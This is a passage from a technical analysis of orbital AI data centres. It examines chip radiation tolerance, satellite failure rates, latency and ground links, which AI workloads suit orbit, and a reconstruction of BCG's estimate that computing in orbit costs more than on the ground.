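In 50 days a chip would absorb about 20 rad behind Google's shielding, or 140 rad at Turyshev's higher dose. Both are far below the 2,000 rad at which the memory Google tested first showed irregularities. An unshielded chip would absorb more, but no operator would fly one, and a satellite's body already provides some shielding.

BCG's range closely matches the 35 to 49 days between silent errors in Google's test. Elbert and colleagues give no source for the figure in their text, so this may be a coincidence. But BCG seems to have mistaken the time between errors for the time to failure, even though a chip that gives one wrong answer every six weeks has not failed.

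BCG's own remedies also show that the 30 to 50 days can't be the time to permanent failure. BCG expects space-qualified chips to improve resilience by up to 2x and layered shielding to extend operating life by up to 1.5x. Together these would extend 30 to 50 days to at most 90 to 150 days, far too short for a satellite meant to work for five years. The figure is therefore no reason to doubt the forecast, although BCG should correct or explain it.

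### The H100 on Starcloud-1

Running a chip in orbit is a better test than putting it in a beam. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched the first Nvidia H100, a data centre GPU, into orbit. Its satellite, Starcloud-1, weighs 60 kg, uses roughly 1 kW and carries four other Nvidia GPUs. In December the company ran a version of Google's Gemini on board and trained nanoGPT, a small language model. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, said in SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites* that it also used the H100 to analyse radar images.

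A few months after launch, Johnston said in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, a podcast interview, that the H100 had not yet caused a restart. The chip could not run continuously because Starcloud had packed the electronics in a material that absorbs heat by melting, which only works in bursts. The satellite was still in orbit about five months after launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Space data center startup Starcloud raises $170M at $1.1B valuation* (2026). There is no public figure for how many hours the chip has run, or for when, if ever, it stopped.

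This is useful evidence against failure within 30 to 50 days, because a chip absorbs radiation whether or not it is running. It is little evidence that a chip would last five years. At Google's rates, a single chip would rarely crash in its first few months, so a clean record over that time is unsurprising. Johnston also has a commercial interest in selling satellites.

Johnston was less confident about power delivery and solid-state drives. In 2022 the Aerospace Corporation tested four commercial drives in a proton beam, and one failed permanently. *Learning in Orbit* (2026), a paper on training AI aboard a spacecraft, gives the resulting estimate of a 10% chance of permanent failure after two years at around 500 km. At the same rate, more than a fifth of the drives would fail within five years. An operator can carry spares, but the part of an orbital computer most likely to fail may well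 be cheaper than the GPU.

### Living with errors

Johnston argues that AI models tolerate flipped bits because their output varies anyway. A chatbot asked twice for a poem will write two different poems, so a small disturbance in the calculation usually doesn't matter.

This holds for brief errors but not for lasting ones. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an image classifier running on a programmable chip in a proton beam. After one fault, the chip gave the same wrong answer to 39 images in a row at its normal speed, and the system log, a memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. Only two such faults occurred, although the beam delivered about as many protons as the chip would receive in 36 years in orbit, by Google's conversion. Such faults would still be frequent across a fleet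 of a million chips, and they would matter more to a customer processing tax records than to one requesting a poem.

The standard remedy is to combine several defences. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that reveal and repair a flipped one, and the system regularly rereads the memory to catch errors before they accumulate.
- Critical calculations run more than once, so that the system can compare the results.
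- Long jobs save their progress at checkpoints, so that a crash costs minutes of work instead of days.
- Software checks whether outputs are plausible.

Most of these methods use some computing time or memory. Repeating every calculation would halve a satellite's useful output, so an operator would do so only for work that needs it.

Radiation-hardened chips avoid many of the errors but are a poor choice for AI. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston says they have at most a hundredth of the computing power of the best ordinary chips. A fully hardened chip can cost almost $250,000, compared with a few thousand dollars for one with little or no hardening, according to Analysys Mason's *Data centres are increasingly being launched into space*. Van Berkel rules them out for affordable AI computing, though Starlink satellites use some. A sensible design would use hardened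 parts for steering and power control, where an error could result in the loss of the satellite, and ordinary chips for the AI work.

Nvidia is now adapting its ordinary designs for space. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the company presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned with SpaceX.

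### How a failed part can cost a satellite

Chips also fail on the ground for reasons unrelated to radiation, but a technician there can swap the faulty part. Meta's training of Llama 3 on H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon*. That is about once every three hours, not every few minutes as the article says.

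Nobody can replace failed parts in orbit, and Computer Weekly reports BCG's view that one failed GPU or component can mean the loss of the whole satellite. This seems too pessimistic for a GPU. A satellite with 100 chips that loses one still has 99, provided the designer ensures that a failed chip can't short-circuit the power supply or block the coolant. Starcloud plans to bypass failed parts, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare chips the simplest solution.

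The main danger is the failure of parts that all the chips share. CALCE's *Risk and Reliability in Space-Based Data Centers*, a summary of a study involving the University of Maryland, identifies power and communications as single points of failure. A leak in the cooling loop could be just as bad. Duplicating these parts makes the satellite safer but heavier.

### What a 30% failure rate means

BCG's initial failure rate is 30% "per constellation deployment", in Computer Weekly's words, with no time period given. If 30% of satellites failed every year, only 17% would survive for five years, which would make the business unviable. The figure more likely means that 30% fail over a working life of about five years, or roughly 7% a year.

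Turyshev's model shows what such losses do to a fleet. If satellites fail at a constant rate λ and would otherwise work for T years, the share of the planned computing that they deliver is

share = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The table applies this to the failure rates in BCG's cost scenarios, assuming a five-year satellite life and a fleet of 10,000 satellites (1 GW) that the operator keeps at full strength.

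| Failures over five years | Annual loss rate | Planned computing delivered without replacements | Replacements needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 97% | 2,050 |
| 10% | 2.1% | 95% | 2,110 |
| 20% | 4.4% | 90% | 2,230 |
| 30% | 6.9% | 84% | 2,380 |

Even at 30%, failures add only 19% to the number of replacements, because every satellite needs replacing after five years anyway. Failures would still noticeably raise the operator's costs, and BCG assumes they fall to 10% in its forecast of a 1.5x premium.

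Starlink, with more than 10,000 satellites in orbit, is the obvious comparison. SpaceX decommissioned 260 of them in six months, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026). That rate is about 5% a year, or 23% over five years, which looks close to BCG's starting point.

But operators also decommission satellites that still work. Some are old, and SpaceX has told the US Federal Communications Commission that it may bring down many that would never have failed, to avoid leaving a few in orbit that it can't steer. Figures from the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's satellite catalogue suggest that only about 1.1% of second-generation Starlinks had failed about three years into their five-year lives. At that rate, fewer than 2% would fail in five years.

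A 10% failure rate therefore looks achievable for a mature fleet. But Starlink achieved its record after launching thousands of satellites and redesigning them several times, and its satellites don't have to pump 100 kW or more of heat through a large liquid radiator. The first computing satellites could easily do worse, and 30% is a reasonable guess for their failure rate.

### Replacing or repairing

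Operators could send robots to repair satellites instead of replacing them. Elbert and colleagues think robotic servicing could make a satellite last two to three times as long, extending its life from 5–7 years to 10–21. They rate it at only technology readiness level (TRL) 4 to 5 and expect it to need more than ten years. Part of the delay is commercial, because few companies will invest in repair robots until there are large fleets to repair. The first large fleets will therefore have to operate without them.

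Short chip lives make this less of a problem. Nvidia releases new GPUs about every two years, so STL Partners' *Can orbital data centres overcome terrestrial constraints?* warns that a satellite could run outdated chips for most of a five-year life. Starcloud designs its satellites to last as long as their chips, five or six years, and has no plans to repair the first few generations. If a robot kept such a satellite running for ten years, its chips would be far out of date.

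In Turyshev's example, the value of a chip's work falls at a rate of 20% a year relative to the newest chips, so the second five years of a satellite's life would be worth only 37% as much as the first five. Johnston points out that old chips may be worth running for longer in orbit, because the electricity costs nothing once the satellite is there. That would raise the 37% somewhat, but doubling a satellite's life would still fall well short of doubling the value of its work.

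Chips age as fast on the ground as in orbit, but an operator can't upgrade the ones in orbit early, and they also age while waiting for assembly and launch. If chips depreciate by 20% a year, they lose about a tenth of their value in a six-month wait.

Repairing satellites that break early makes more sense, but the savings are limited. BCG's current 20-year cost of $660 million to $750 million per megawatt equals roughly $17 million to $19 million per 100 kW satellite for each five-year generation. If a satellite broke halfway through its life, its remaining work would be worth about $6 million to $7 million, allowing for the ageing of its chips. A repair visit would have to cost less than that, and the limit would fall as satellites became cheaper.

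Replacing only the computers would save more. GPUs account for up to 55% of spending in BCG's estimate. The rest includes the cost of building and launching the solar panels and radiator, which might also work with a second generation of chips. The robot would have to disconnect power, data and coolant lines and fit new hardware without causing a leak, and the satellite would have to be designed for this from the start. A satellite with a five-year life that is working in 2040 will have been launched in 2035 or later. On BCG's timeline, servicing becomes routine in 2036 at the earliest, so manufacturers would have to build in the connections before they knew whether any robot would use them.

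## Checking data links and the kinds of AI work that fit

A working satellite is useful only if customers can send it data and get results back in time. Its link to the ground determines which jobs it can do alone, and the jobs that many satellites can share depend on the links between them.

### Following a request to orbit and back

*Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) models a prompt's trip through a network of relay satellites to an AI model on a satellite 650 km up in a dawn-dusk orbit. The table breaks the trip into stages.

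| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| User up to a relay satellite at 550 km | 2.7 ms |
| Across to the computing satellite by laser | 0 to 37 ms |
| Processing an 8,000-token prompt | about 500 ms |
| Back across to a relay satellite near the user | 0 to 37 ms |
| Down to the user | 2.7 ms |

Distance therefore adds 5 to 80 ms. The 500 ms would be much the same on the ground, since it comes from measurements of a 235-billion-parameter model in a ground data centre.

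The distance varies because a dawn-dusk orbit passes over places where the Sun is rising or setting. A user near the equator at noon or midnight is almost a quarter of the way round the world from the orbit's path. Every 1,000 km between the user and the orbital plane adds about 7.3 ms to the round trip, assuming satellites are spread all the way round the orbit so that one is always near the point closest to the user.

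Other routes are slower. If the request goes by fibre to a ground station near the orbit, the round trip takes 6 to 150 ms. A relay through geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, takes about 520 ms wherever the user is.

These delays are normal for the internet. Singh's *Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?* (2026) gives fibre round trips of 20 to 30 ms across the United States and round trips of 120 to 180 ms between continents. At its closest, a satellite is as quick to reach as a local data centre. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives a minimum round trip of 4.7 to 8.0 ms and compares it to the single-digit millisecond delay of Amazon's data centre zone in Los Angeles.

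### Routing, queues and waiting for a ground station

The figures for orbit cover only the time light takes to travel. Real networks add detours, and traffic has to queue at busy satellites.

*Deep Tech to Space* (Weiss, Sagmeister et al., 2026), a study supporting the European Space Agency, simulated a network of 200 satellites linked by lasers. The average path between two satellites took 63 ms over about eight hops, and the slowest took 122 ms. These appear to be one-way times, because 8 ms per hop matches the time light takes to travel between linked satellites. A denser network should allow straighter routes, but congestion, which the simulation left out, would add delay.

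A satellite without relays can exchange data only while a ground station is in view, which Turyshev puts at 20% of the time in a representative case. In a 97-minute orbit, that leaves 78 minutes without a link. That delay is acceptable for an overnight job but not for a chatbot, so any interactive service needs a relay network that is always available.

### Does work needing a reply within 50 ms stay on Earth?

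In the white paper covered by Computer Weekly, BCG keeps applications that need a response in under 50 ms on the ground. Distance alone doesn't always rule out running them in space. In Troch and colleagues' model, a signal's round trip takes 50 ms for a user about 6,100 km from the orbital plane. London is never more than about 5,200 km from it, so the round trip there takes at most 43 ms. At the equator, the round trip exceeds 50 ms for about four and a half hours around noon and again around midnight.

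But 43 ms leaves only 7 ms of a 50 ms limit for routing, queues and computation, so BCG is right that an operator could not guarantee a 50 ms reply from orbit.

Few AI jobs need a very fast response, though. Starcloud's Johnston told McKinsey that the exceptions include high-frequency trading and certain games, and that people generally don't notice delays below about 200 ms. Troch and colleagues also consider a few hundred extra milliseconds acceptable for chat.

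BCG's August article goes further and says interactive AI assistants are better suited to the ground because of communication delays. But if a model takes 500 ms to start answering, an extra 80 ms makes little difference. Delay is therefore a weak reason to keep chatbots on Earth, though there may be good reasons, such as cost.

Delays are a bigger problem for AI agents, because an agent may call tools on the ground many times in a row. Fifty calls from orbit at 80 ms each add 4 seconds, compared with a little over 1 second from a data centre across the country. Through a geostationary relay, they add 26 seconds. Any of these delays is acceptable in a task that runs for an hour, but not for a robot waiting for its next instruction. Running the tools in orbit beside the model would avoid many of the calls to the ground.

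### Radio and laser links to the ground

BCG puts current radio systems at 1 to 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) and laser links at more than 200 Gbps. The laser figure is realistic as a peak, since a NASA mission called TBIRD sent data to the ground at 200 Gbps in 2023, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. The average is much lower. Turyshev calculates it as

average rate = peak rate × time in view × chance of clear sky × link efficiency × share of ground-station time

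Clouds block lasers, so an operator needs several ground stations in different places. If each of four stations has clear sky half the time, independently, the chance that at least one is clear is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. With a station in view 20% of the time, 70% link efficiency and no competition for the station, a 200 Gbps laser then averages 26 Gbps. The average would be 14 Gbps with one station and 28 Gbps with eight. If the four stations share so much weather that they provide only the availability of two independent ones, the average falls to 21 Gbps.

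Radio works better through cloud, but satellite operators have to share a limited range of frequencies. BCG expects higher frequencies to provide three to five times as much bandwidth but to need more power to get through the atmosphere.

Laser beams are narrow enough to avoid interfering with each other, so the bottleneck becomes the number of ground stations. If each of the 10,000 satellites in a 1 GW fleet is in view 20% of the time, about 2,000 need a link at any moment, and giving each its own laser link would take 2,000 ground telescopes under clear sky. Weiss and colleagues describe optical ground stations as scarce and costly. Operators could instead send the traffic through fewer gateway satellites, but the gateways' links to the ground would still have to carry all of it.

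Weather doesn't affect lasers between satellites, though sunlight can blind their receivers. Weiss and colleagues assume a link shuts down when it points within 30° of the Sun. A dawn-dusk orbit largely avoids these shutdowns, because the Sun stays at least 59° from the orbital plane.

### How much data each job needs

Turyshev defines communication intensity as the bits exchanged with the ground divided by the joules of energy the computers use:

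Γ = D / E

A satellite can run a job continuously only if the job's intensity, in bits per joule, is below what the link supports. For a 100 kW satellite running at 80% of capacity, an average of 26 Gbps supports about 328,000 bits per joule. With the same time in view and link efficiency, a 10 Gbps radio supports 17,500 bits per joule and a 1 Gbps radio supports 1,750.

Turyshev gives no energy figures for particular AI jobs, so the examples below require assumptions. For text, suppose a user sends 1,000 tokens and receives 1,000. At four bytes per token, that is 64,000 bits. Gaalema and colleagues estimate 0.213 joules per token for a Rubin-type chip, so generating the reply uses 213 joules and the intensity is 300 bits per joule.

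For video, suppose the satellite uses 0.1 kWh to generate a ten-second clip that plays at 10 megabits per second. The clip contains 100 million bits and takes 360,000 joules to generate, which is about 280 bits per joule.

| Job | Bits exchanged | Energy, joules | Bits per joule | Link needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reply | 64,000 | 213 | 300 | Slow radio |
| Generating a ten-second clip | 100 million | 360,000 | 280 | Slow radio |
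| Analysing an hour of uploaded video | 18 billion | 192,000 | 94,000 | Laser |

At 300 bits per joule, a satellite that spent all its time writing text would need only 24 megabits per second, about as much as a home broadband connection. Even if the clip took a hundredth of the energy assumed, it would need 28,000 bits per joule, less than a tenth of what the laser supports.

Analysing video is much harder because all the footage has to be uploaded. The last row assumes a 5 megabit-per-second recording and a model that processes one frame per second, at 250 tokens per frame and the same 0.213 joules per token. Reading a token usually takes less energy than writing one, so the real intensity could exceed even the laser's limit. Uploads are also slower than downloads on most satellites, typically by a factor of ten or more, according to Singh.

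Operators also have to send new models to the satellites. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, would take about five minutes to upload at 26 Gbps. At a tenth of the average speed of the 10 Gbps radio, it would take 16 hours. The operator could send it to a few satellites and have them copy it to the rest by laser. Small updates are easier, and *AI Infrastructure in Space* reports that software on the Chinese satellite BUPT-2 cut the time to transmit application updates by 57% on average.

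When data is already in orbit, processing it there reduces traffic on the data links instead of adding to it. Singh turned satellite images into simple outlines of the clouds in them and cut the data by at least 99.7%. The test used archived images and discarded nearly everything except the clouds, so it shows only what is possible for one narrow task.

### When one satellite is too small

Van Berkel expects a handful of racks to be enough to run a trillion-parameter model for interactive users, and thinks a single satellite could do it in the near term. Satellites would then not need to exchange data to produce an answer. Memory speed would limit performance, as it does in a ground rack, so he models the same performance in orbit and on the ground.

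If the model doesn't fit on one satellite, operators can split the work between two. The first processes the prompt and passes its working memory to the second, which writes the answer. Troch and colleagues calculate that this transfer would take 24% to 31% of the wait for the first word over a 100 Gbps link, but only 4% to 6% at 800 Gbps. The satellites could be 1,000 km apart, since that distance adds just 3.3 ms.

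Splitting the model's internal layers is much more demanding because data must go back and forth between satellites at every layer for every token. For a model with 94 layers on satellites 100 km apart, the travel time alone is 63 ms per token, which limits each user to 16 tokens a second. Reaching 100 tokens a second with little overhead requires satellites within about 1 to 3 km of each other.

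### Why training needs dense connections

Computer Weekly reports that BCG counts training among the workloads sensitive to latency. That is misleading, because a training run can last months and nobody waits for each step. Training is difficult to do in space because of how much data the chips exchange with each other.

In the most common arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works on a different slice of the training text, and calculates how every parameter should change. All the groups then average their results before starting the next step, to keep the copies identical. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), this exchange needs high capacity across the whole network, while chips that split individual calculations also need fast links to their close neighbours.

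Van Berkel compares a ground centre of roughly 1 GW with 8,000 satellites, treating each satellite as one rack. The racks on the ground use a Clos network, in which layers of switches connect any rack to any other in a few steps. The satellites can link only to their neighbours, in either a flat grid or a cube, except for extra links that join opposite edges in both layouts. They fly a few hundred metres apart and use 100 Gbps lasers like those on Starlink.

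The key measure is bisection bandwidth, the total capacity of the links between two halves of the network. For N satellites with links of capacity B, it is 2 × N^(1/2) × B in the grid and 2 × N^(2/3) × B in the cube. In the ground network, it grows in proportion to the number of racks.

Van Berkel assumes a trillion-parameter model that exchanges 12 bytes per parameter and processes a million tokens per step. Each step therefore sends 12 terabytes (TB) between the halves of the network. The table converts his results into time per step, given that the computing takes about 3 ms.

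| | Ground | Satellites in a grid | Satellites in a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 8,000 racks | 89 × 90 | 20 × 20 × 20 |
| Links per rack or satellite | 72 | 4 | 6 |
| Capacity per link | 800 Gbps | 100 Gbps | 100 Gbps |
| Bisection bandwidth | 28,800 TB/s | 2.25 TB/s | 10 TB/s |
| Time to exchange 12 TB | 0.4 ms | 5.3 s | 1.2 s |
| Same, with 10,000 Gbps laser links | – | 53 ms | 12 ms |

On the ground, the exchange takes less time than the computing. In orbit, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for it, and training would run about 400 times slower in the cube and 1,800 times slower in the grid. Even with lasers 100 times faster, it would still run 4 to 18 times slower. Larger satellites wouldn't help, because there would be fewer of them and so fewer links between the two halves.

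Van Berkel calls the model crude, and its result depends heavily on the amount of text per step. With ten times as much text, the computing would take 30 ms and the slowdown would shrink by a factor of ten. But the model leaves out problems such as keeping thousands of satellites in position and steering up to 48,000 laser beams. He concludes that even ten years looks optimistic for cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit.

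A method called DiLoCo lets each group train alone for many steps before combining results, so van Berkel's claim that there are no obvious alternatives to averaging at every step is too strong. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that the method has cut communication by a factor of up to 500, for models of up to 10 billion parameters, and tolerates delays of several seconds. A 500-fold cut would remove the bottleneck in van Berkel's cube but leave the grid about four times slower than the ground.

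A later version also tolerates failures, which would suit satellites. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), researchers at Google simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. The chips spent 86% of their time on useful work when split into sixteen independent groups, compared with 40% in a single group. The team used only on the order of a thousand real chips, all on the ground. Training the largest models this way in orbit remains unproven, but van Berkel's analysis doesn't rule it out.

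### Google's formation of 81 satellites

Google proposes flying the satellites very close together. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km, with neighbours 100 to 200 m apart. Received laser power varies with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance quadruples the power. Short links can therefore use the fast transceivers found in ground data centres, which need hundreds of times more light than ordinary satellite lasers deliver.

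Each link would carry 24 colours of light at 400 Gbps each, for a total of 9.6 terabits per second (Tbps). Satellites less than about a kilometre apart could add parallel beams for more capacity. In a bench test, Google achieved 0.8 Tbps in each direction over a short distance. Its simulations suggest that gravity would hold the formation roughly together, with only modest thruster use.

This would largely solve the problem of running models too large for one satellite, and could make medium-sized training jobs practical. Van Berkel's formula gives about 0.3 seconds of computing and 0.5 seconds of data exchange per training step for a 9 × 9 grid with 10 Tbps links, so training would take a little under twice as long as on 81 ground racks.

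But 81 satellites of 100 kW provide only 8 MW, and van Berkel says the largest training runs already use tens of megawatts. The number of satellites grows with the square of the formation's radius, so 8,000 of them would need a radius of about 10 km and would again face the bottleneck in van Berkel's table. Several small formations could each train a copy of the model and combine results occasionally, as in DiLoCo, but nobody has tested that in orbit. Flying close together also doesn't improve the link to the ground.

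### Which workloads fit

Singh scores workloads out of five for how well they suit orbit. Processing satellite data scores 4.2 to 4.4, language model work of the kind run overnight scores 3.2, and training scores 3.0. These scores are judgements. Singh marks language models down because they don't shrink the data they receive, though this matters little when the data is text.

BCG's division of AI workloads is mostly sound technically, but it excludes text chat without good reason. The data links could therefore support a larger share of workloads in space than BCG forecasts, if customers are willing to pay for it. The table assumes satellites of about 100 kW with laser links.

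| Workload | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Batch document work, translation and tagging | Fits | Needs little data and can wait |
| Image and video generation | Fits | Uses a lot of computing for each bit sent |
| Analysing data collected by satellites | Fits | The data is already in orbit |
| Text chat and search | Fits, with a relay network | Distance adds at most about 80 ms |
| Agents that use tools on the ground | Might fit | Each call adds another round trip |
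| Analysing video uploaded from the ground | Might fit | Could exceed the capacity of the link |
| Running models too large for one satellite | Might fit | May need satellites within about 1 km of each other |
| Training small and medium-sized models | Might fit | Needs close formations or methods like DiLoCo |
| Training the largest models | Does not fit on current evidence | Needs far more capacity between satellites |
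| Trading, some games and fast robot control | Does not fit | No operator could guarantee a reply within 50 ms |

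## Rebuilding the cost comparison

Elbert and colleagues compare the cost of building, running and replacing one megawatt (MW) of AI computing over 20 years. They estimate that it would cost $660 million to $750 million in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground, which makes orbit 2.5 to 3 times as expensive today. The comparison assumes that the industry has solved its technical and manufacturing problems, so no customer could buy orbital computing at that price this year.

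BCG has released enough figures to rebuild a rough version of its model. The calculations below start from the midpoints of its cost ranges, $705 million in orbit and $265 million on the ground. BCG may have calculated its totals differently.

### The orbital bill, item by item

Launch is the easiest item to rebuild:

1. Launching 1 GW costs $30 billion, so launching 1 MW costs $30 million.
2. Satellites last about five years, so the operator pays for launch four times in 20 years, or $120 million.
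3. If 30% of satellites fail, the operator has to launch 30% more of them, which raises the total to $156 million.

That is 22% of $705 million, the same share that Computer Weekly reports from the white paper.

Chips make up roughly half of the orbital total according to BCG's article, and up to 55% according to the white paper. At 53%, chips cost $374 million. The remaining $175 million has to cover the solar panels, the radiators, the rest of the satellite and operating costs. The table works backwards from these totals to the cost of one set of satellites, enough to supply 1 MW for five years.

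| Item, $ million per MW | One set | Four sets | With 30% failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30 | 120 | 156 | 22% |
| Chips | 72 | 288 | 374 | 53% |
| Everything else | 34 | 135 | 175 | 25% |
| Total | 136 | 542 | 705 | 100% |

At 20 kg per kW, $34 million per MW is about $1,700 per kg. On these figures, a satellite without its chips costs slightly more to build than to launch.

Free launch would therefore cut the cost in orbit by only $156 million, to $549 million, which is still 2.1 times the cost on the ground.

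### What the chips cost

BCG appears to assume that each set of chips in orbit costs $72 million. Four sets would cost $288 million before any failures, which is more than BCG's midpoint estimate for the entire ground data centre, including the building and 20 years of electricity. BCG is therefore almost certainly using different chip costs for orbit and the ground.

Other estimates are less than half as high. Parrack and Moorhouse use $25.6 million per MW for computing hardware, whether in orbit or on the ground. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $30 million, plus $14 million for the building, power equipment and everything else. *To Boldly Go*, a cost analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), gives about $32 million.

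BCG may be counting spare chips, space-qualified versions or the cost of packaging and testing computers for orbit. It may also assume that operators on the ground keep their chips for longer than five years. The published figures don't show which of these, if any, apply. *Space-Based Data Centres*, from the Technical University of Munich, also lists the cost of computing hardware as a barrier. But data centres on the ground have to buy that hardware too, so it widens the cost gap only if data centres in orbit need more of it or a more expensive kind.

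The consultancy Wood Mackenzie and BCG largely agree on the orbital cost. Wood Mackenzie's *Orbital Data Centres Cost Three Times More Than Terrestrial Alternatives* estimates $170 billion for 1 GW in orbit, and BCG's total works out at $165 billion to $188 billion per GW for each five-year set. Launch and satellites make up about 60% of Wood Mackenzie's estimate, which leaves about $68 billion for chips and anything else, close to BCG's implied $72 billion.

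Wood Mackenzie says that orbital costs would have to fall by 70% to match costs on the ground, and that this is achievable only if launch keeps getting cheaper at its historical rate. If launch and satellites make up 60% of orbital costs, cheaper launch could not be enough on its own, because even making both free would cut costs by only 60%.

The chip figure matters less for the premium than for the dollar totals. Suppose chips cost $30 million per MW in both places:

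- **In orbit**, four sets of chips with 30% failures cost $156 million. Adding $156 million for launch and $175 million for everything else gives $487 million.
- **On the ground**, four sets of chips cost $120 million. The building and power equipment add $14 million if they last 20 years, and running costs add about $19 million, based on van Berkel's estimate of $0.9 billion to $1 billion a year per GW. The total is $153 million.

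Both totals fall substantially, but computing in orbit now costs 3.2 times as much as on the ground, slightly above BCG's range. The unexplained chip spending is a good reason to distrust BCG's totals, but it doesn't inflate the cost of orbit relative to the ground.

### How failures change the premium

In BCG's central scenario for the next five to ten years, launch prices fall by 67% and satellite weight falls by 50%. Launch then costs about $500 per kilogram and satellites weigh 10 kg per kilowatt, so launching 1 MW costs $5 million instead of $30 million. The table compares BCG's premiums with two reconstructions, one using BCG's implied chip costs and one using $30 million per MW in both places.

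| Scenario | BCG | Rebuilt, BCG's chip costs | Rebuilt, equal chip costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, 30% failures | 2.5x–3x | 2.7x | 3.2x |
| Improved, 30% failures | 1.8x | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| Improved, 20% failures | 1.6x | 1.7x | 1.6x |
| Improved, 10% failures | 1.5x | 1.6x | 1.5x |

The fit is good, though some of it may be luck. It also depends on an unstated assumption by BCG that halving a satellite's weight halves the cost of building it. If lighter satellites cost as much to build as today's heavier ones, the premium is about 2.0x, assuming 10% failures and equal chip costs. Lighter satellites could plausibly cost that much, because they need thin panels and radiators that nobody yet makes in large numbers.

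In BCG's model, satellite failures raise nearly all costs. The operator pays for 1.3 satellites for each one it needs at a 30% failure rate, and 1.1 at a 10% rate. Moving from the higher rate to the lower one therefore cuts the premium from 1.8x to 1.52x (1.8 × 1.1 / 1.3), which matches BCG's 1.5x. If failures added only to launch costs, the premium would stay at about 1.8x, because launch is by then about 5% of the total cost.

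Parrack and Moorhouse treat failures differently. They assume that 9% of chips fail each year, so that 38% have failed after five years, and they add 38% to the cost of launch and of all hardware except the chips. They exclude the chips because an operator on the ground would have to buy the same replacements. This is fair when chips fail one at a time. BCG's method is right for the loss of a whole satellite, because the satellite's working chips are lost too and a ground data centre has no equivalent loss.

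BCG probably overestimates the cost of satellite failures, because most satellites do some work before they fail. If failures are spread evenly over five years, a 30% failure rate adds only 19% to the number of satellites needed, and a 10% rate adds about 5%. That would lower BCG's 1.8x to about 1.65x and its 1.5x to about 1.4x. The full 30% would be correct if most failures happened soon after launch, which is possible for a new design.

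### Launch price and weight

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from today's costs with equal chip prices.

| Change | Premium |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2x |
| Ground electricity costs twice as much | 3.0x |
| Failure rate falls from 30% to 10% | 2.7x |
| Launch price falls by 67% | 2.5x |
| Launch is free | 2.2x |
| Satellite weight halves, and build cost with it | 2.1x |
| Satellites are free apart from chips and launch | 2.0x |

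Halving the satellites' weight lowers the premium more than free launch would, because it reduces two costs. No single change brings the premium below 2x, so reaching BCG's 1.5x requires cheaper launch, lighter satellites and fewer failures together.

In BCG's more aggressive scenario, which assumes larger satellites and what it calls full Starship economics, the premium falls to 1.2x with 10% failures and 1.1x with 5%. These premiums are almost impossible to reproduce with BCG's implied chip costs, because at a 10% failure rate the chips alone would cost 1.2 times the ground bill. With chips at $30 million per MW, the premiums can be reproduced if building and launching a set of satellites costs $10 million to $12 million per MW, compared with $64 million today. Launch at $100 per kilogram would account for only $1 million of that, so the scenario depends on much cheaper satellites at least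 as much as on Starship.

### What BCG leaves unstated

BCG probably doesn't discount future spending (count later dollars as worth less than today's), though the article doesn't specify. Discounting at 10% a year would cut the 20-year launch cost to $88 million, or 12% of the total instead of 22%. It would barely change the premium, because most of the spending recurs every five years both in orbit and on the ground. With equal chip costs, a 10% discount rate lowers today's premium from 3.2x to 3.1x and the future premium from 1.5x to 1.4x.

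The interest rate could matter more if lenders see orbit as riskier. Nishball and colleagues assume that financing costs 15% a year in orbit at first and 10.3% on the ground. That difference alone raises the cost of nearly identical servers from $1.81 per GPU-hour (one chip running for one hour) to $2.00.

BCG tested different prices for electricity on the ground, but the text gives neither the prices nor the results. This is a strange omission, because free solar power is the usual argument for orbit. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* uses 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), with chips running at 71% of capacity and cooling and other overheads adding 14%. Electricity then costs $590,000 a year per MW, or about $12 million over 20 years, which is less than a tenth of the rebuilt ground bill. Electricity on the ground would have to cost about 60 cents per kWh, over seven times as much,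 to offset a 1.5x premium for orbit.

BCG doesn't state how long chips last on the ground either. Epoch AI puts the full annual cost of a ground data centre at $8.5 million per MW, well below BCG's $11.5 million to $15 million. Its estimate rises to about $13 million if the computing hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 million if it lasts seven. Shorter chip lifespans could explain BCG's high ground cost, but higher chip prices would explain it equally well.

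The text also omits the cost of communicating with the ground. Turyshev estimates that an optical ground station costs $5 million to $50 million. A 1 GW fleet would need about 2,000 of them for direct laser links, for a total of $10 billion to $100 billion, which could exceed the cost of launching the fleet. Satellites that mostly process text could use radio and avoid nearly all of this expense.

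### Why other models disagree

Nishball and colleagues publish the most detailed breakdown. They price a 30.5 kW cluster of 16 Nvidia chips at $4.1 million in orbit and $1.4 million on the ground. The servers cost about $1 million in either place. Everything else costs eight times as much in orbit. That ratio rises to 17 per hour of use because they expect the satellite to last five years and the ground building 15.

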